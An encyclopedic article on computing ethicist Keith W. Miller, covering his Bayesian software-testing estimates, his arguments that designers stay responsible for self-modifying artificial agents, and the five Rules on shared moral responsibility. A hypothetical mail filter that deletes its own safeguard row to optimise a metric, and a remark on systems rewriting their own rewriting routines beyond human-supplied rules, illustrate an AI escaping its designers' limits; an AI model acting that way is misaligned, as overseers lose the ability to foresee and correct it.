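# Keith W. Miller on Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts and Artificial Agents

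## Miller's career and the debate over machines as moral agents

Keith W. Miller is a computer scientist and computing ethicist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis. Since 2008 he has argued, with Frances Grodzinsky, Marty Wolf, Deborah Johnson and other co-authors, that people stay morally responsible for what computing systems do, including systems that learn and rewrite parts of their own programs. Moral responsibility in this debate means being answerable for one's behaviour and its effects on others. It differs from legal liability because a court can make a company pay for an accident that was nobody's moral fault.

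Artificial agents are programs or robots that act with some independence from the people who made or use them. Philosophers disagree over whether such agents can also be moral agents, meaning that their actions can be judged morally right or wrong as their own. Miller came to this debate through software testing and has spent much of his later career disputing a well-known argument that artificial agents can be moral agents.

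### From software testing to computer ethics

Miller trained as a teacher and then as a mathematician before earning a doctorate in computer science at the University of Iowa in 1983, according to his *About Keith Miller*. For most of the next ten years he taught at the College of William and Mary in Virginia and consulted for NASA's Langley Research Center (*Keith Miller Professional Experiences*). His research then used mathematics to estimate how likely a program was to fail. According to the University of Illinois Springfield profile *Professor Keith Miller studies computer ethics and robots* (2010), he turned to philosophy because of a question that kept coming up in this work and that mathematics alone could not settle: "How good is good enough?"

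He moved to Springfield in 1993 as a professor of computer science with an associate post in philosophy, and stayed until 2013, when he took an endowed chair in the College of Education in St. Louis. Much of his influence in those decades came through professional bodies. From 1994 to 2000 he sat on the joint task force of the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) that drew up the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice. He was editor-in-chief of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* from 2008 to 2011 and became president of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology in 2021; Miller gives the dates in *Professional Memberships and Service*. He also edited *The Ethics of Information Technologies* (2016), a collection, with Mariarosaria Taddeo and Wendell Wallach; it is listed in his *Keith Miller Book Contributions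 and Web Collections*.

According to *Keith W. Miller*, a biography by the conference organiser IAFOR, Miller has led research on how ethics courses affect computer science students, with grants from the US National Science Foundation. Johnson, a philosopher of technology and frequent co-author of Miller's, called him "a wonderful teacher, especially energetic and innovative" in the University of Illinois Springfield's *Keith Miller named first Louise Hartman Schewe and Karl Schewe Professor* (2009).

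The fourth edition of Johnson's textbook *Computer Ethics* (2009) names Miller as a contributor. Its opening chapter, Johnson and Miller's *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, proposes studying sociotechnical systems, which include an artifact together with the people, relationships, other artifacts, customs and procedures around it. The chapter rejects the old view that technology is neutral and that only its uses raise moral questions. One of its cases concerns Ada, a nursing-home resident in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease, whose daughter must decide whether the home may put a radio tag the size of a grain of rice under Ada's skin. The tag works only because the home has sensors around its grounds, staff who look for Ada when she wanders, medical records to check the tag against, and a guardian with the authority to consent. This approach includes people in the description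 of a computing system, and Miller's later work on responsibility depends on keeping them in it.

### What a clean test record is worth

Flight software and medical devices often pass every test, but testers cannot conclude that the program has no faults, since the next input may make it fail. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas for this situation. They combine the results of random tests with the input distribution (how often each kind of input occurs in real use) and a prior assumption about how likely the software is to fail. Jeffrey Voas, Miller's regular partner in testing research, was one of the paper's seven authors.

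The simplest case goes as follows. Let p be the unknown probability that the program fails on a single run, and suppose that T tests have all passed. Before testing, the tester treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any particular p, the chance that T independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^T. Bayes' rule weights each possible p by that chance, so that high failure rates, which make a clean record improbable, lose most of their weight. The average of the weighted values is the estimate:

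p̂ = ∫ p(1 − p)^T dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^T dp = 1 / (T + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. With no tests at all the estimate is one half. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, took their Bayesian model from the 1992 paper and used this formula to assess self-driving cars. Estimates of the same type remain in use: *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the uniform starting assumption as a common approach in safety work.

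An average can hide how high the failure rate p might be, so testers also want an upper bound. In *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, Voas, Voas and Miller used a formula from the computer scientist Richard Hamlet. After T tests without a failure, the upper bound on p at confidence level C is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/T). If the true failure rate were higher than the 95% bound, all T tests would pass less than one time in twenty.

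| Clean tests in a row (T) | Estimated chance of failure per run, 1/(T + 2) | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.258 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0295 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00299 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000299 |

After a thousand runs without a failure, the estimated failure rate is still about one in a thousand, and the true rate could plausibly be three times that. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one failure in the next thousand runs is 1,000/2,001, or almost exactly one half.

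Life-critical software has to meet a far stricter standard, which Voas and colleagues put at perhaps one failure in a billion runs. They estimated that random testing would need decades to show that a program meets it. At one test a second, a billion tests without a failure take about 32 years. They also used the upper bound on the probability of failure to calculate an insurance premium. If a failure would cost $1 million, the premium for a single run is roughly $258,000 after ten tests without a failure. After a million such tests it falls to about $3, but a program that runs a thousand times a day would still cost about $3,000 a day to insure.

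The input distribution matters as much as the number of tests. Haensel and colleagues split a program's inputs into classes, apply 1/(t + 2) to each and weight the results by how often each class occurs. Suppose a program has passed 998 tests on common inputs, which make up 90% of its use, and 8 tests on rare ones. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.011. If the unchanged program then moves to a setting where half of the inputs are rare, the estimate rises to about 0.05.

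Other researchers have questioned the assumptions, for conflicting reasons. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, pointed out that no starting assumption represents pure ignorance. The uniform assumption gives a 90% probability to failure rates above one in ten, which is pessimistic for a program that has reached acceptance testing. They thought that treating the ranges 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.001 to 0.01 as equally likely was closer to how people ordinarily reason about software. By that standard, 1/(T + 2) usually overestimates the failure rate.

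Assuming that tests are independent can also cause errors in the opposite direction. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allowed for failures that cluster, as happens when a series of similar inputs falls in a region where the program fails. In the most extreme case of their model, every test repeats the first result, so ten thousand tests without a failure provide no more information than one. They concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

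Miller and Voas looked for evidence that testing alone could not give. Their paper *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* broke a software failure into three steps: an input makes the program execute a fault, the fault corrupts the program's data, and the corruption survives into the output. They estimated the chance of each step by experiment. To estimate the last one, they repeatedly halted a program partway, altered a value, let the program continue, and recorded the fraction of trials in which the output changed. They argued that if a program readily exposes its faults, a clean test record is stronger evidence that it is correct. But Bertolino and Strigini pointed out that a program built so that any fault shows up often in testing will also fail often in use if a fault slips through.

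All of these methods assume that the program in use is the one the testers ran, and Haensel and colleagues call for a new assessment of every new version. Learning software changes its own program in response to its interactions, so testers have no fixed program to assess.

A better estimate also cannot settle whether one failure in a thousand runs is acceptable, or who should answer for it. Voas and colleagues distinguished who is liable for a catastrophic failure from how great the liability is, and their model dealt with the size of the liability. Miller's work in ethics takes up a moral version of the question of who is liable.

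### The case for artificial moral agents

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that programs can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether a machine could have a mind, and Floridi and Sanders wanted a "mind-less morality" that would make this question unnecessary.

Their main tool is the level of abstraction (LoA), the set of features one chooses to observe when describing a system. They hold that a system is an agent only relative to a given LoA, where it must meet three criteria. Interactivity means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. Autonomy means that it can also change its state without a stimulus. Adaptability means that it can change its transition rules, the rules by which one state leads to the next. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify because it responds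 to the room's temperature but never changes how it responds.

Floridi and Sanders's example of a program that does qualify as an agent is a webbot that filters email. It reacts to incoming messages and works without waiting for commands. It also learns its owner's preferences, so a newsletter it let through in January may go to the junk folder in March. An observer who sees only the messages and where they go will find that the webbot meets all three criteria. If the observer then reads the code, they will find an algorithm that records the owner's past choices and checks that record whenever a new message arrives. The webbot is applying one fixed rule to new data, so to this observer it is no longer adaptable and no longer an agent.

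Miller and his co-authors labeled the viewpoints that matter most in such cases. LoA1 is the level of the user, who sees what the webbot does with the mail. LoA2 is the level of the designer or developer, who also sees the code. LoAS is the level of society, where the observable features include effects on people who neither built nor installed the filter, such as an applicant whose letter it throws away.

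Floridi and Sanders move from agency to moral agency by adding a threshold, a limit on the features that the chosen LoA makes observable. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. The test suits software particularly well because the observations are often numbers. For the webbot, the limit might be one legitimate message lost per week. Checking whether the webbot has stayed within that limit doesn't require inquiring into its motives.

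But somebody has to choose the limit, and for an email filter that is a person. The definition of a good agent is also harder to apply than it looks, because it covers all of the agent's actions and a record covers only past ones. By the calculation in the 1992 paper, a filter that has respected its threshold in a thousand trials has about an even chance of violating it at least once in the next thousand. An adaptable filter may also be following different rules by then. Observers can therefore never fully establish that such an agent is good, although they can detect evil actions when they occur.

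Floridi and Sanders separated moral accountability from moral responsibility, and they did not conclude that the webbot deserves blame. In their sense, an agent is accountable if it is the source of a morally good or bad action, whether or not it has the intentions that responsibility requires. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is the source of a good action, though nobody supposes that the dog thought about its duties. Organisations can be moral agents in the same way.

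Their reason for the distinction is largely practical. Many people may contribute to a large computing system, and it can do harm without any one of them being clearly guilty. If people had to find a guilty human before responding, the harm might continue. Once they recognise the program as the source, they can deal with its bad conduct directly by modifying it, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it.

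That is a real advantage, but it is less clear that it requires calling machines moral agents. Manufacturers recall faulty brakes without calling the brakes moral agents. Floridi and Sanders can answer that a webbot, unlike brakes, adapts. But their own example weakens this answer, because the webbot no longer counts as adaptable at LoA2, the level at which the people who could repair it work.

Their theory also leaves open how much responsibility those people bear. The 2004 argument allows a webbot to be accountable for a lost message while its designer is responsible for having built it badly. Miller and his co-authors feared that designers would treat a machine's accountability as releasing them from their own responsibility, and in papers from 2008 they argued that a designer's responsibility remains whichever level an observer adopts.

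## Why responsibility does not pass from designers to machines

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas discussed whether angels could be moral agents. One difficulty was that they might not be independent enough from God to make genuine moral choices. In *Angels and artifacts*, Miller and Larson (2005) compared this problem with the new claim that programs could be moral agents, considering both from a software developer's viewpoint. They also discussed speed bumps, which change how people drive without any intelligence. According to Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, they placed human beings at one end of a continuum and speed bumps at the other. On this view, a speed bump is not a moral agent, but it carries the morally significant intentions of the people who built it. Semler doubts that people and everyday objects belong on one scale, or that better technology moves an artifact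 along it. Borrowing from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Semler compares expecting such progress to trying to reach the moon by climbing ever taller trees.

A year later Miller and Deborah Johnson published *A dialogue on responsibility, moral agency, and IT systems* (2006). They admitted they were not close to agreement on several important points, and called what they had found "a web of connecting ideas". Miller made firmer arguments in two papers published in September 2008 with different co-authors, one on the rules inside an artificial agent and the other on what people decide such systems are.

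### The designer's table

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. They used Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to argue that the designer remains responsible. In their model, a table controls the agent by giving its next state for each combination of current state and event. The agent may have no ability, some ability or full ability to change this table.

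An invented mail filter can illustrate the difference. It keeps a separate state for each sender. While the state is "delivering", that sender's messages go to the inbox, and while it is "blocking", they go to the junk folder. The table has three rows:

| Row | Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivering | Owner opens a message | Delivering |
| 2 | Delivering | Owner deletes a message unread | Blocking |
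| 3 | Blocking | Thirty days pass | Delivering |

In the unmodifiable version, the owner deletes a recruiter's message unread, and the recruiter's next messages go to junk. A month later they reappear in the inbox, although nobody has changed the settings. At LoA1, the user's level, the filter looks adaptable because its response to the recruiter changed, and autonomous because the second change had no visible trigger. At LoA2, the designer sees a clock and three rows that have not changed. If a job offer from the recruiter arrives on day 15 and the owner never finds it, the cause is row 2, which the designer wrote.

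Grodzinsky and colleagues concluded that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They also thought that the view from LoA2 distinguishes such an agent from a human being, because nobody can look inside a person and find a complete list of rules written by someone else.

In the modifiable version, the filter can change one entry, the waiting time in row 3. It doubles that time, up to a limit of 90 days, whenever the owner deletes a returning sender's message unread. After one such deletion the wait is 60 days, so a job offer that arrives on day 45 goes to junk, though the original table would have delivered it. The designer never typed the number 60, but wrote the doubling rule and the limit, and could have listed every waiting time the filter can reach: 30, 60 and 90 days.

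The fully modifiable version can rewrite, delete or add any row to reduce the number of messages that the owner deletes unread. After a year it has deleted row 3, so blocked senders stay blocked. It has also added a row that blocks new senders whose wording resembles that of blocked ones. This rule, which no person wrote or foresaw, now blocks a letter from an employer who has never written before.

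Grodzinsky and colleagues allow that an agent with a fully modifiable table might be capable of learning* and intentionality*. The asterisks distinguish these capacities from human learning and intention, so the argument does not depend on whether a program really learns or intends anything. In the mail filter, learning* would mean rewriting rows in response to what the owner does, and intentionality* would mean directing those changes towards fewer unread deletions. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that even if the agent also met all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, the designer would retain "strong moral responsibility". A possible reason, in the filter's case, is that somebody decided to leave row 3, the safeguard that let senders back in, open to deletion.

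"Strong" responsibility is less than "full" responsibility, so other people can share it, and the agent is not excluded. This may be why Semler lists the paper among those that draw on Floridi and Sanders's mind-less morality, even though the paper opposes their conclusion about machines with fixed rules.

A fully modifiable table may also be rarer than one might expect. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Hew (2015) examined self-modifying code, machine learning, evolutionary computing and several other techniques, and found that the part of the program that makes the changes stays as a programmer wrote it. In the mail filter, this part is the routine that counts unread deletions and chooses which rows to rewrite. If one treats this routine as a separate machine, its table is unmodifiable, so by Grodzinsky and colleagues' reasoning the designer is fully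 responsible for it. Hew extends this conclusion to the whole system.

Hew turned this into a general test. A system is not a moral agent if every chain from the system to the supplier of its rules, to the supplier of that supplier's rules, and so on, reaches people outside the system after a finite number of steps. Those people are responsible for the system. The chain reaches people in one step for a mousetrap, and in two or more for a program that another program wrote. In Hew's view, the length of the chain makes no difference. If a thousand generations of machines each built the next, and the last one built a mousetrap, it would be an ordinary mousetrap, and its human makers would be as responsible for it as if they had built it by hand.

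A system could escape Hew's test by rewriting the part of itself that does the rewriting, until nothing its makers supplied was recognisable. The chain would then run in a loop and never reach a person. Hew thought neural networks might one day allow this, though not if their rules came from training by people. In 2015 Hew judged such systems to be beyond foreseeable technology, but that judgement about engineering would weaken if AI systems took over the design and training of their successors. Hew's test could not then identify anyone as responsible. Grodzinsky and colleagues' claim would still be useful, because somebody would have chosen to start the loop.

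### What people make of independent machines

Johnson and Miller's (2008) argument in *Un-making artificial moral agents* draws on science and technology studies, which treats technology as a product of social life, and does not depend on the contents of any table. Their main concept, as Luthra (2018) explains in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, is interpretative flexibility, which means that while a technology is new, its makers and users have not yet agreed on what it is or what it is for.

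Electronic synthesizers went through such a period in the 1960s. Bob Moog and Don Buchla independently built instruments from similar components. Moog added a piano-style keyboard, while Buchla used touch-sensitive pads because he wanted a new source of sound that was not limited by the twelve-note scale. The circuits did not determine which of these a synthesizer was. Moog's version eventually prevailed through buyers' choices and shared standards, and the meaning of the word settled.

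Johnson and Miller thought that the meaning of "artificial agent" was still open in this way. They therefore considered it misleading to ask whether such systems truly are moral agents, as if there were already an answer to discover. They asked instead, "What should we 'make' of them?" Here, "make" can mean interpret or build, and their argument concerns both. They wanted people to keep computer systems tethered to human beings when describing and designing them, so they advised against the terms "artificial agent" and "artificial moral agent". Miller did not follow this advice consistently. His paper with Grodzinsky and Wolf, published the same month, has "Artificial Agents" in its title.

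Johnson and Miller also objected to how Floridi and Sanders used levels of abstraction. As Hew reports, they pointed out that a level of abstraction can establish that a computer is a moral agent only if it includes an account of what being moral is. Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability do not provide that account, so somebody has to add it separately.

Luthra agrees that technology is tethered to people but would keep the vocabulary of moral agency. Luthra argues that treating machines as if they were moral agents reveals moral differences between them, and so helps show how much responsibility their makers have. Chop, a robot Luthra imagines, only cuts vegetables and needs only ordinary safety measures. Luthra also imagines Jamie, a kitchen robot that plans and cooks whole meals, and serves the children their pet cat. Jamie's designers cannot foresee every situation in a household,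 so Luthra thinks they should give it some capacity for moral reasoning.

Comparing Jamie with Chop does clarify what designers owe, and it shows that studying the morality of machines need not distract from human responsibility. But the lesson can be stated without the disputed term. Jamie's designers have more to do because Jamie has a wider range of tasks than Chop and meets more situations that nobody planned for.

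It is harder to establish whether the term itself does harm. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to others in social situations, not a quantity that an individual person or machine possesses. They suggest that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, because blame could then move from the developers to the neural network. This supports Johnson and Miller's worry about the word, but it does not show that companies succeed in shifting blame.

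The word "agent" has since spread. In 2024, for example, Google introduced Gemini 2.0 as a model for a "new agentic era". By Johnson and Miller's own account, meanings become harder to change once makers and users agree on them, so their advice about terminology was more likely to be adopted in 2008 than it is now. The spread of the word affects their larger argument less, because a company can call its software an agent without calling it a moral agent.

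People could decide to make something else of these machines, which is a difficulty for the larger argument. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) starts, much as Johnson and Miller do, from a system of people and technology together, but it treats responsibility as a role within that system and distributes the role among humans and artificial agents. If the matter is still socially open, this is one of the options. Johnson and Miller therefore need a reason to prefer tethering, and their reason is the distribution of power. In a passage that Luthra quotes, they write that "those who decide about its design and adoption have enormous power". Assigning part of the responsibility to a machine would not reduce that power, and could make the people who hold it less answerable for how they use it.

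### The responsibility gap

Both arguments face a problem when a learning machine causes harm even though everyone involved did their job properly. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary products, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying how the product behaves. Someone who burns down the house with a normally working candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

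Learning machines complicate this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower whose elevators learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody could have predicted this particular wait. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. In another of Matthias's cases, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child and injures the child.

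Matthias traces a gradual loss of control through the history of programming. Someone who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. Someone who trains a neural network has to infer from its behaviour what it has learned, and someone who uses simulated evolution to produce programs doesn't even write the program that does the job. The programmer turns from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". Matthias argues that nobody has enough control to be responsible, but he does not conclude that the machine becomes responsible instead. He also considers it unrealistic to give such machines up.

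The fully modifiable mail filter is a case of this kind, and Grodzinsky and colleagues hold its designer strongly responsible. Much of the disagreement concerns what the designer is responsible for. Matthias asks about one particular wait on the 34th floor, which nobody controlled, but people did control the decisions to build the elevators, let them keep learning after installation, and sell them. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling them if the manual fails to disclose the dangers, but calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. Hew, however, thinks the main point is that individual people choose to build and use unpredictable machines, and that some of the responsibility belongs to them.

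Miller's earlier work on testing strengthens this reply. Matthias dismisses statistics as an answer because knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee how any one of them will perform. But a manufacturer who sells a product with an estimated failure rate has made an informed choice. The estimate is less reliable for a system that keeps learning, but the manufacturer can also know this when deciding to release the system.

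Matthias's medical example involves such a choice. A program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks they did the best they could and so cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm. They may well have chosen correctly, but patients who went through weeks of needless fear could reasonably ask why the programmers accepted more false alarms, and the programmers are the people who could explain.

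Blame would still be unfair in some cases. If the elevator's makers tested it thoroughly, published its limits and had no safer design to offer, it would be unjust to resent them for the executive's loss, as Matthias says. But Matthias describes two senses of responsibility. In one, a person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked. In the other, they are a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and praise. Matthias makes control a condition of both, but control over the decision to release the system seems enough for the makers to owe an explanation. The designer of a learning machine therefore keeps strong moral responsibility if it means being answerable in this way, though Matthias's cases are good counterexamples if it means blame for every harm the machine does.

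Johnson and Miller's tethering helps before the machine is in use. Matthias says society can either stop using learning machines or face the responsibility gap. While a machine's design is still open, people can also insist that its learning stay within limits somebody has checked, like the mail filter's 90-day maximum. Such limits make a machine less useful where its value comes from its freedom to adapt. Tethering also cannot supply a human supervisor where there is none, as in the clinics that would use the cancer program.

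### Grown children and designed agents

Luthra compares designers to parents of young children, who need considerable supervision, and such parents have a good deal to answer for. The comparison does not support a designer who claims to be released from responsibility once a machine has learned enough on its own. That claim would depend on a likeness to parents of adults, who shaped their children's characters but do not answer for what those children do now.

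By Hew's test, grown children differ from machines because an adult in her right mind helps supply her own rules, so they never come only from other people. Hew proposes this but does not prove it, and a sceptic could reply that genes and upbringing supplied whatever an adult uses to revise her rules.

A simpler difference is that a grown child can take over responsibility from the parents, and can explain, apologise and make amends. The mail filter cannot do this, so if its designer stops answering for it, the employer whose letter disappeared has one fewer person to turn to. The comparison with parents therefore helps designers only if the machine can itself be responsible.

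Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2016 and 2019 that artificial agents cannot be responsible, because people design them. They compared a designed agent to a manipulated human being, who does not meaningfully control their own actions. If a hypnotist plants an irresistible urge to steal in someone's mind, most people would blame the hypnotist.

Philosophers of free will discuss a close parallel, which they call design cases. In one, a god assembles an embryo so that the adult it becomes will one day rob a bank. The design seems to remove the robber's responsibility, but on the mainstream theories of responsibility, being designed does not by itself rule it out. Defenders of these theories give different reasons, each of which can be extended to artificial agents. One is that origins do not matter, so the robber is responsible if she understands the reasons against robbery and can act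 on them. Another requires that she also had a chance to examine and revise the values she began with. A machine would have more trouble meeting this second condition, since it would need a suitable history as well as suitable abilities.

Semler thinks artificial moral agents are possible in principle, even without consciousness, but argues that existing AI systems, including large language models, cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states.

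The replies to design cases challenge one part of Grodzinsky and colleagues' argument. According to Hew, Grodzinsky and colleagues assume that a system is not a moral agent if its behaviour can be ascribed explicitly to its designer, and the god's bank robber might be a counterexample. But their claim that the designer stays responsible does not depend on this assumption. Someone who trains a child to pick pockets is still to blame for the thefts after the child has grown up and is responsible for them too. Similarly, a designer could share responsibility with a machine that had acquired some of its own.

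## Five rules for sharing responsibility among people

Most computing systems have several designers, as well as managers who approve them, companies that buy them and people who use them. Even if designers stay responsible, we still have to work out what all these people owe one another. Miller had worked on that question since the early 1990s, long before he replied to Floridi and Sanders.

### Who bears the risk

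Miller was drawn from testing into philosophy by the question "How good is good enough?", which became the title of a 1994 paper he wrote with Robert Collins, Bethany Spielman and Phillip Wherry. They assumed that errors would happen, since people can misuse even a perfect program, and asked when a provider may release software and how to protect the people its errors could harm. One of their examples was the failure that crippled AT&T's long-distance telephone network in January 1990.

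The paper distinguishes four parties. For software that helps fly an airliner, the provider is the company that writes it, the buyer is the airline and the user is the pilot. The passengers belong to the penumbra, the people affected by software they neither make nor use.

The paper borrows a test from the political philosopher John Rawls to judge whether the parties share the risk fairly. Rawls asked what rules people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. In the software version, the negotiators do not know which of the four parties they will belong to. Suppose that releasing the flight software three months early would save $2 million but add one chance in 10,000 of an accident costing $100 million. The expected loss is only $10,000, so a provider who compared the totals would release it early. A negotiator who might turn out to be a passenger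 would notice that the passengers bear the danger and get none of the savings. Rawls gave priority to whoever is worst off, and by that standard the early release is unfair unless it also helps the passengers, perhaps by replacing a more dangerous system.

The economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls that people behind the veil would choose whatever gave the best average outcome, which here could favour early release. But even on Harsanyi's view, the provider has to count the passengers' losses as if they were its own.

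Programmers with a deadline rarely have time for an imaginary negotiation. *Paramedic Ethics for Computer Professionals* (Collins and Miller, 1992) had already offered them a quicker way to organise the facts of a dilemma, and tried it on two realistic cases. Collins and Miller compared the method to a paramedic's work because it does not replace a specialist's full analysis. *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007) mentions it alongside similar step-by-step procedures and warns that none of them can produce an answer mechanically.

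### Many hands

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer patients, gave massive overdoses to six people, three of whom died. The software contained serious errors, and the engineers had left out hardware safety mechanisms that earlier models had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) also lists poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports as causes. On its own, any one of these failings might have killed nobody. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to establish who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

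Loui and Miller used the Therac-25 to separate several meanings of "responsible". The operator, who started each treatment, was causally responsible. The developers were responsible by role for designing the machine, and the manufacturer could have been legally responsible for damages. In these senses, if one person is responsible, another usually is not. But moral responsibility is usually shared, and Loui and Miller insisted that sharing does not leave it so "atomized" that nobody has any. They imagined a team that publishes a faulty statistical analysis of network traffic. Members may do different parts of the repair, but all are responsible for getting it done, and together they owe their readers a correction.

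### From two principles to five rules

The Rules, as their signatories call them, grew out of a workshop on 3 and 4 March 2010, where about 40 people discussed the ethics of pervasive and autonomous information technology. *The rules* (Davis, Miller and Wolkenstein, 2011) recounts that Ken Pimple, the workshop's director, suggested some principles for this technology, but Miller thought that principles for computing artifacts in general had to come first. Miller began a short document that he jokingly called the "manifesto" and tried early drafts on Johnson, the psychologist Chuck Huff and Joe Herkert. By May the group included Helen Nissenbaum, whose work had made the problem of many hands familiar in computing.

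The first version had two principles and the next had three rules. In July 2010 Miller sent version 22 to 77 people, many of whom had not been at the workshop. Version 27, current in 2011, had five rules. As coordinator, Miller collected suggestions, combined them into new versions and sent these to everyone who had signed. A set of "meta-rules" governed how the text could change. Davis and colleagues remark that academics, especially philosophers, do not always emphasise what they agree on, and that the document was an attempt to do so. That may explain why it leaves words such as "reasonable" open to interpretation.

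Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, print version 27 and report more than 50 signatories from nine countries. In plain words, the rules are:

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact | They are morally responsible for the artifact and its foreseeable effects, together with those who knowingly use it. |
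| 2 | Everyone who shares that responsibility | Nobody's responsibility shrinks merely because more people join in. Each person answers for what that person could reasonably foresee. |
| 3 | People who knowingly use the artifact | They are morally responsible for that use. |
| 4 | Designers, developers, deployers and knowing users | They must make a reasonable effort to take account of the sociotechnical systems around the artifact. |
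| 5 | Designers, developers, deployers, promoters and evaluators | They must not deceive users, openly or by implication, about the artifact, its foreseeable effects or its surroundings. |

A computing artifact is any artifact that includes an executing computer program, from a phone to a robot. The Rules concern moral responsibility, not legal liability. Grodzinsky and colleagues point out that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even for software that people use exactly as intended. Such a disclaimer may protect a company in court, but it doesn't change the staff's responsibility under Rules 1 and 2.

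### Responsibility that does not divide

Under Rule 2, shared responsibility is not a "zero-sum game". If it were a fixed sum, ten engineers who approved a release would each carry a tenth of it, and adding ten more approvers would halve everyone's share. A company could then make each employee's responsibility as small as it liked by adding approvers. Damages are divided this way, because a court that awards $1 million has to split that amount among those who owe it. The duties to explain a decision, warn users and fix a fault don't shrink when more people share them. For example, an engineer's duty to speak up about a flaw is no lighter because nine others could also have done so.

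The word "foreseeable" limits this responsibility, though less than it may seem to. Miller (2011) writes in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, an article for the magazine *IT Professional*, that the responsibility includes a duty to try to predict how people will use and misuse the artifact, and to monitor its effects after release. The designer of the self-modifying mail filter could plead ignorance of the lost job application only if they had tried to find out what the filter might block. After release, the designer would also have to check what was landing in the junk folder.

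The Rules expressly make no exception for neural nets or programs that modify themselves. They thus extend the conclusion that Miller and his co-authors reached in 2008 about a single designer to a whole group of people. They also require more of that group when a program keeps changing, because predictions made before release go out of date and the group has to make up for this by monitoring the program.

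Foreseeable effects can include harm done by strangers. Sufficiently large quantum computers could break the most common encryption methods, so anyone who had one could read messages they intercepted. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold the developers of these machines morally responsible for that situation and its effects on society, even though other people would do the eavesdropping. This standard is demanding, but it does not forbid the research.

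Rule 4 extends the duty to an artifact's surroundings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes, which carried a sophisticated tracking and targeting system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers. Its crew had mistaken the plane for an attacking military aircraft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian but did not dispute the identification because their captains thought Aegis gave the Vincennes better information. A designer who tested only the equipment would not have found this danger, because it came from other crews' trust in Aegis.

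Rule 5 also covers people who promote or evaluate an artifact, such as a salesperson or a reviewer. Miller had argued in 1998 for "software informed consent", modelled on medicine. Developers would explain to customers, in terms they understand, both the known faults and the probability that undiscovered ones remain. His formulas for programs that have passed every test give one such probability. Grodzinsky and colleagues give the example of Intel, which at first played down an error that made a chip get certain divisions wrong. After engineers protested, Intel corrected the design and replaced the chips for free, which won back its customers' trust.

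### The same software in two settings

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many computers send messages to a website until ordinary visitors can hardly reach it. Usually the attacker has secretly installed the attack software on other people's machines. The owners of these machines are in a sense using the software, but unknowingly, so Grodzinsky and colleagues hold the people who deployed it responsible for the damage.

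They contrast this with a 2010 attack by supporters of WikiLeaks, a website that had released secret US government documents. Financial companies had cut ties with the site, depriving it of its main source of funding. The supporters posted attack software on Facebook and urged people to install it. The organisers then used the volunteers' computers to make the companies' websites almost completely inaccessible. The volunteers had knowingly handed over control of their computers when they chose to install the software, so Rule 3 made them responsible for its use.

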